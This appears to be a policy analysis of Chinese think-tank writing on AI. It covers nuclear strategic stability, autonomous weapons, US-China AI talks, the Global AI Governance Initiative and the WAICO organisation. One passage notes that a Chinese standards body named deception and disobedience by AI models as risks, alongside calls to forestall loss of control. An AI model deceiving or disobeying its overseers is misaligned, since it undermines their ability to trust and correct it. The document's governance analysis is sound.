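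Both articles assume that AI is at an early stage and will take a long time to develop. Li tells American readers that this is why a crash programme won't secure dominance, and Chinese readers that it is a reason to be patient and trust the country's young engineers. Neither article repeats the interview's charge of cognitive warfare. Li seems to fit her conclusions to her audience without changing her view of the technology, although the articles were also written for different occasions, which alone might explain the contrast. Whatever the reason, Li Zheng's demands on Washington show that CICIR researchers don't save their criticism for readers at home.

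### Two routes to instability

Strategic stability means that nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. It exists when each side could still retaliate after an attack. AI could weaken it by speeding up decisions or exposing hidden weapons.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If a warning system reports an attack, officers have to check the report and leaders have to decide what to do within that time. Software that sorts the sensor data in seconds could leave people more time for checking. But if each government expects the other to act at machine speed and prepares to respond as fast, neither will wait for the second radar reading that would expose a false alarm.

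Several Chinese authors whom Su and Yuan translate worry about military uses of AI. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing argued in 2021 that people would find it hard to intervene when an intelligent warning system raised a false alarm. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting wrote in 2022 that an opponent could tamper with the data. Wu Xiaolong and colleagues thought commanders were unlikely to trust a system that couldn't explain its instructions. That distrust could be disastrous if an alarm were real, though it would help if the alarm were false.

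The second route is the detection of hidden missiles. Nuclear powers put missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once, but AI might find them by searching satellite images and other sensor data. Zhang Dongdong warned in 2022 that this could replace mutual vulnerability with "unilateral" assured destruction. This matters particularly to China, whose arsenal is growing fast but still relatively small.

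Jia Zifang and Wang Dong disagreed, arguing in 2020 that AI would not fundamentally change whether American, Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons could survive an attack and get through missile defences. A hypothetical example shows why they may be right. If a country had 100 mobile launchers and an attacker destroyed 95, the remaining five could still hit five cities, and few leaders would risk that.

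But Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng had pointed out in 2019 that AI could threaten stability just by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible. A government that fears for its missiles may build more of them, or keep them ready to launch at short notice, even if the enemy's sensors are much worse than it believes. So this route could do harm before the technology works, and engineers' assurances that it doesn't work yet would not remove the danger.

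AI could also make nuclear powers safer. Better analysis of warning data would make surprise less likely. In 2022, Han Hongtao described how AI might protect command networks against cyberattack and let them repair themselves. Leaders who trust that their orders will get through after an attack can wait before deciding whether to launch. Image analysis that finds launchers could also count them under an arms control treaty. The inspected country would have to consent to this, but an enemy can use the same software for targeting without consent. The stabilising uses look real, but they depend more on prior agreement than the destabilising ones do.

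It is unclear where CICIR and CIIS researchers stand in this debate. Su and Yuan rarely give the affiliations of the writers they review, and their notes don't mention either institute or its journals. The writers whose affiliations they do give work elsewhere, such as in the PLA or at a state missile manufacturer. But Su and Yuan call their review "not exhaustive", so the institutes' staff may well have written on the subject.

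Li Yan's warning about misjudgement is compatible with both routes, but she writes about technological uncertainty in general. A CICIR essay of 13 May 2026 comes closer to discussing nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social security problems. It called for "constructive strategic stability" between China and the United States, apparently meaning a steady relationship between the two countries rather than the balance of nuclear forces.

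### Autonomous weapons and the decision to launch

China's official position on autonomous weapons is permissive. A 2022 working paper accepts weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" so long as they are always under human control. Su and Yuan thought it unlikely that China would propose limits on developing military AI, given how fast it was adding AI to its forces. One Chinese author they quote complains of "considerable ambiguity" because Beijing had not made clear whether it wanted to ban autonomous weapons or only regulate them. Concordia AI reports that in September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that major powers should prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Ma was speaking for the government, so his speech doesn't show what CIIS researchers think.

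Su and Yuan found broad agreement among Chinese policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that people should make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons and that AI should only assist. China's 2021 position paper on military AI requires human control of weapons but doesn't explicitly mention nuclear weapons.

Agreement on who makes the decision does not settle how much AI should be used in the system that informs it. Long and Xu wanted nuclear powers to ban AI from nuclear command and control. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao called a complete ban unrealistic and wanted both countries to weigh the possible benefits and agree on red lines. Sun works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, so his paper doesn't show what either institute thinks. His position is probably more practical, because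 a ban would cover software that checks sensor data for errors as well as software that recommends a launch, and neither side could easily inspect the other's code.

### The 2024 statement and the 2026 dialogue

The dialogue that Li Zheng wrote about opened in Geneva in May 2024. AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reported that American officials complained of China's "misuse of AI" while the Chinese side protested against US restrictions. Li had predicted that the restrictions would worsen the atmosphere. Three months later, Yuan Sha of CIIS discussed the dialogue in *China-U.S. AI Dialogue More Relevant than Ever* (2024), which starts with American fears about AI in that year's presidential election. Yuan wanted the talks to convey each country's concerns and clear up misunderstandings.

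In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan later called this their first substantive joint statement on the national security risks of AI, in an article for China-US Focus. The agreement commits both leaders to a principle that Chinese experts already widely accepted. It does little about either route to instability, because a president with five minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system is still formally in control, and the agreement does not limit the use of AI to find the other side's launchers.

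The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about eighteen months. After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Malay Mail, 2026). China's announcement gave no agenda. AI Safety in China reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. This is a narrower subject than military AI, and one where the two governments' interests overlap more.

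None of these accounts credits CICIR or CIIS with the statement or the dialogue, and the dates don't suggest much influence. Biden and Xi had agreed to talk before Li Zheng made his proposals, and CICIR's essay on strategic stability came out on the day Trump's visit began.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. At the end of August officials still hoped to hold them before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had just said that Washington must prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion.

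## Proposals for international AI rules

China's proposals for worldwide AI rules appeal largely to the countries left out of its talks with the United States. The main proposal is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

### The Initiative's eleven points

Backer (2024), in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案*, reprints the Initiative's eleven proposals with five Chinese commentaries. Some would fit into almost any government's AI policy: AI should serve human welfare, developers should protect privacy and avoid discrimination, and a testing system should sort AI by risk level and help keep it under human control.

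Other points concern how states treat one another. The Initiative says that a country supplying AI abroad should obey the recipient's laws and not use the technology to manipulate opinion or interfere in politics there. It also says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups based on ideology and "unilateral coercive measures" that cut off supplies. It doesn't name the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious target. In its last point, the Initiative calls for developing countries to have a greater say and supports *discussing* an international AI body within the UN framework.

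Backer compares the Initiative with European and American frameworks and thinks each one projects its home political and economic model abroad. The Initiative's point about interference supports this view, because it would protect one-party rule from foreign criticism just as well as it would protect a small democracy from foreign disinformation.

### Li Yan's essay and the joint report

In a May 2024 essay, Li Yan of CICIR praises the Initiative for covering almost every area of AI governance. She thinks AI governance is a matter of balancing security and development. To prevent harm, she wants experts to distinguish between risks that come from the technology, its uses, the rules and AI's overall effect on society. She also writes that a risk nobody can predict should count as high.

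Applied strictly to the most advanced models, that principle would favour delay. But Li also wants government departments to stay open and flexible and to learn as they go. She doesn't explain which consideration should give way when a promising model has unpredictable effects. CICIR's December 2024 essay also describes the difficulty as one of "balance" without resolving it.

Li's more distinctive argument is that AI should not be "winner-takes-all", and that a widening gap between rich and poor countries would itself keep AI from doing good. On this view, slow development is one of the dangers a poor country faces, and caution doesn't automatically make it safer. She urges developing countries to take the initiative in learning about AI.

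The *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, available on China Daily's website, followed in November 2024. CICIR is listed fourth among the fifteen bodies that launched it, and CIIS is not listed. The preface credits the research to experts from eleven named organisations, including CICIR, and others. The chapters are unsigned, so the report's arguments have to be attributed to the group.

According to the joint report, countries already agree on general principles but differ on what those principles mean in practice, and the forums that deal with them are highly fragmented. Developed countries have the large AI companies and the older, more influential forums. Most developing countries have no leading AI company, care more about building capacity, and have little influence over the rules. The group blames unnamed countries for making this worse with exclusive blocs and technological blockades.

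The joint report lists ten issues, from national sovereignty to intellectual property. It briefly mentions loss of control in a passage on ethics, under the heading "Human-Machine Emotions and Bioethics". An appendix of governance documents includes a 2024 statement on "red lines" for AI from a meeting of scientists in Beijing, but the report proposes no red lines of its own.

The joint report's three principles are respect for sovereignty, balance between development and security, and equality among countries. Its recommendations go somewhat further than the Initiative's. The group wants governments to work towards establishing a UN body, whereas the Initiative only supported discussing one. It also wants a common cross-border framework for assessing risk, and emergency contacts between major powers. The joint report is more cautious on military AI, which it leaves to a separate international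 process, while the Initiative asks major powers to act responsibly in this field.

### Cai Cuihong's diagnosis

In the article that CIIS published in *China International Studies* in August 2025, Cai describes similar problems: fragmented rules, a high concentration of technology and resources, and a growing divergence between American, European and Chinese approaches. Cai writes that technology companies and standards bodies have become "quasi-governance actors", which shape the rules without being governments, and that countries of the Global South are at a structural disadvantage in setting the agenda, making rules and getting the technology.

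Cai proposes China's approach as the remedy, combining development with security and self-reliance with openness, and adding cooperation among developing countries. This addresses the complaint about poorer countries better than the complaint about fragmentation, because what Cai calls an "alternative institutional pathway" would give companies and small governments another system to deal with. China is also one of the few places where AI capability is concentrated, so its approach would more surely shift influence away from the United States than toward countries such as Kenya.

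Cai works at Fudan University, so the evidence from the Foreign Ministry's side still lacks the views of CIIS's own researchers on international rules.

### A central role for the UN

The argument for the UN is that it represents almost every state, while Western governments choose the members of their own AI groups. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, one of the commentators Backer reprints, complains about "small circles" such as the US–EU Trade and Technology Council and AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

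The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can gather evidence and bring governments together. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu endorsed both in September 2025, according to Concordia AI. Stopping the release of a dangerous model would require much more. For example, if governments agreed to bar companies from releasing any model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, they would need a common test, a pass mark, inspectors who could examine models before release, and a penalty for any government that shielded its own company.

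The Chinese texts don't provide any of this. Lu calls the Initiative a non-binding framework that sets only a minimum, and considers this an advantage because countries can adapt it to their needs. Quan Yan of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies warns that governance will remain superficial without methods of verification. The common risk framework in the joint report comes closest to a shared test, but the group doesn't specify which abilities to test or who should run the test. The same report gives every country the right to choose its own governance plan, which a government could cite to refuse inspectors.

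Governments may be starting to name the same dangers. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, identified deception and disobedience as risks of AI models, according to MIRI. Xi had called in July for measures to "forestall loss of control". A shared list of dangers would help engineers design a shared test, although they would still have to agree on how much deception to allow.

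American opposition is a bigger obstacle. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that his government would "totally reject" any attempt by an international organisation to control or govern AI centrally. Concordia AI reports that Ma called for a global consensus on AI governance at the same meeting. Without American consent, a UN body would have no authority over the American companies that build many of the most advanced models. The American refusal also allows Beijing to recommend a UN body without having to decide whether to let UN inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

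### An equal right to develop AI

The argument for an equal right to develop AI is that AI will affect prosperity and power, so a country prevented by others from developing it will depend on them. Li Yan warns against a winner-takes-all outcome for this reason, and Lu makes the same argument when he accuses some countries of using AI to consolidate their technological dominance.

The right to develop AI could mean only that nobody may stop a country's researchers from working, which would require very little of other governments. It could also mean that nobody may withhold the necessary chips and software, in which case governments would have to give up export controls. The Initiative leans towards the second meaning, since it opposes attempts to "maliciously" block the AI supply chain. Because of the word "maliciously", however, a government could still defend its own restrictions as well-intentioned.

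China would gain a great deal from the second meaning, because it has engineers, capital and large AI companies but lacks access to the best chips. Shortages of money, electricity and trained staff probably hinder Lesotho more than American licensing rules do. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* notes that China describes US controls on chips and model weights as attempts to maintain technological hegemony. The principle that Beijing presents as justice for the Global South is therefore also an argument for lifting restrictions on China.

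Self-interest doesn't make the principle wrong, and poorer countries would also benefit from cheaper chips and freely available models. Its weakness is that it attaches no conditions to the right to develop AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy but requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections in return. The Initiative calls for risk testing in a separate point and does not make the right depend on it. An American official who worries that the Chinese army will use exported chips would get no new assurance in return for lifting export controls.

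The Initiative encourages countries to make AI technology open source, but Chinese experts also see a danger in unrestricted sharing. In a 2025 article in *Science*, legal scholars and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek accepted that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and proposed "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced ones, according to Concordia AI. If governments followed that advice, developers might not release the models that poorer countries most want to catch up with.

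### Help for poorer countries

Helping poorer countries build capacity is the least controversial of these ideas. A formal right to develop AI is of little use to a country without computers or engineers. Local expertise also matters for safety. For example, a health ministry without its own specialists has to rely on the supplier's claim that a foreign diagnostic system works on local patients.

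The joint report calls on countries to provide computing power and algorithms, assist the Global South with AI technologies and services, and improve public understanding of AI. Building real capacity is expensive, but the report gives no budget and doesn't specify who would pay. In July 2026 Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China shared them equally among a hundred countries, each would get ten places a year, which might be enough to staff a small government office but not to create an AI industry.

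The main worry is dependence: if engineers train on Chinese models, run them on Chinese equipment and learn Chinese technical standards, their government will find it costly to switch suppliers later. American companies can create the same dependence, so this isn't a reason to refuse Chinese help. A poor country would do better with several suppliers and with training in how to test systems as well as operate them. The Initiative's rule that suppliers must respect local law offers some protection, but only if the government can tell when a supplier has broken the rule.

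### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, when China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Xi raised the proposal again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn and mentioned cooperation on governance rules and technical standards. Concordia AI still found the timeline, leadership and structure unclear.

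Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). But WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

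On 6 November 2026 the standing committee of China's legislature decided to ratify the agreement, Beijing Daily reported. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He also promised to keep working to bring the organisation into operation, Xinhua reported. In late 2026 WAICO had a host city but was still being set up.

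WAICO's Council will make decisions and its Secretariat will carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The organisation's three priorities are building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. None involves testing dangerous models or inspecting developers. The Council can create working groups, so it could still take up the rules and standards that Chinese officials discussed in 2025.

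SESEC listed 37 WAICO members in August. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa had joined, but the United States, India and Japan had not, nor had any member of the European Union. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and leaves open whether they will shape WAICO's standards or adopt China's. That will probably depend more on voting rules and the choice of Secretariat staff than on the principle of equality.

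WAICO also differs from the organisation CICIR had recommended. In November 2024 CICIR and its fourteen partners called for a governance body within the UN framework, and CICIR's December essay called for a UN body too. China then founded and hosted a separate organisation, so the two CICIR texts were a roughly accurate guide to the purpose of the government's next step but not to its form. Chinese officials present WAICO as a complement to the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China may still want a UN body as well.

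### Who would do the technical work

A shared test for dangerous models would need people with the skills to build it. China gathered some of them in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. The association doesn't appear to test models itself, although several of its members do.

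Tsinghua University is at the centre of the network and provides its address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry. Neither CICIR nor CIIS is among the members that Singer and colleagues discuss when describing the network's structure. That is fair evidence that neither institute has a leading role, but either could still have a minor one.

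This suggests a division of labour in which CICIR writes about why AI endangers the nation and what governments should agree on, while universities and technical institutes examine the models. The division is incomplete, because CAICT belongs to the association and also helped launch the joint report with CICIR. Diplomatic experience can also come from outside CIIS. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a Tsinghua research centre, appears to be closely connected to the association, although its website doesn't list her.
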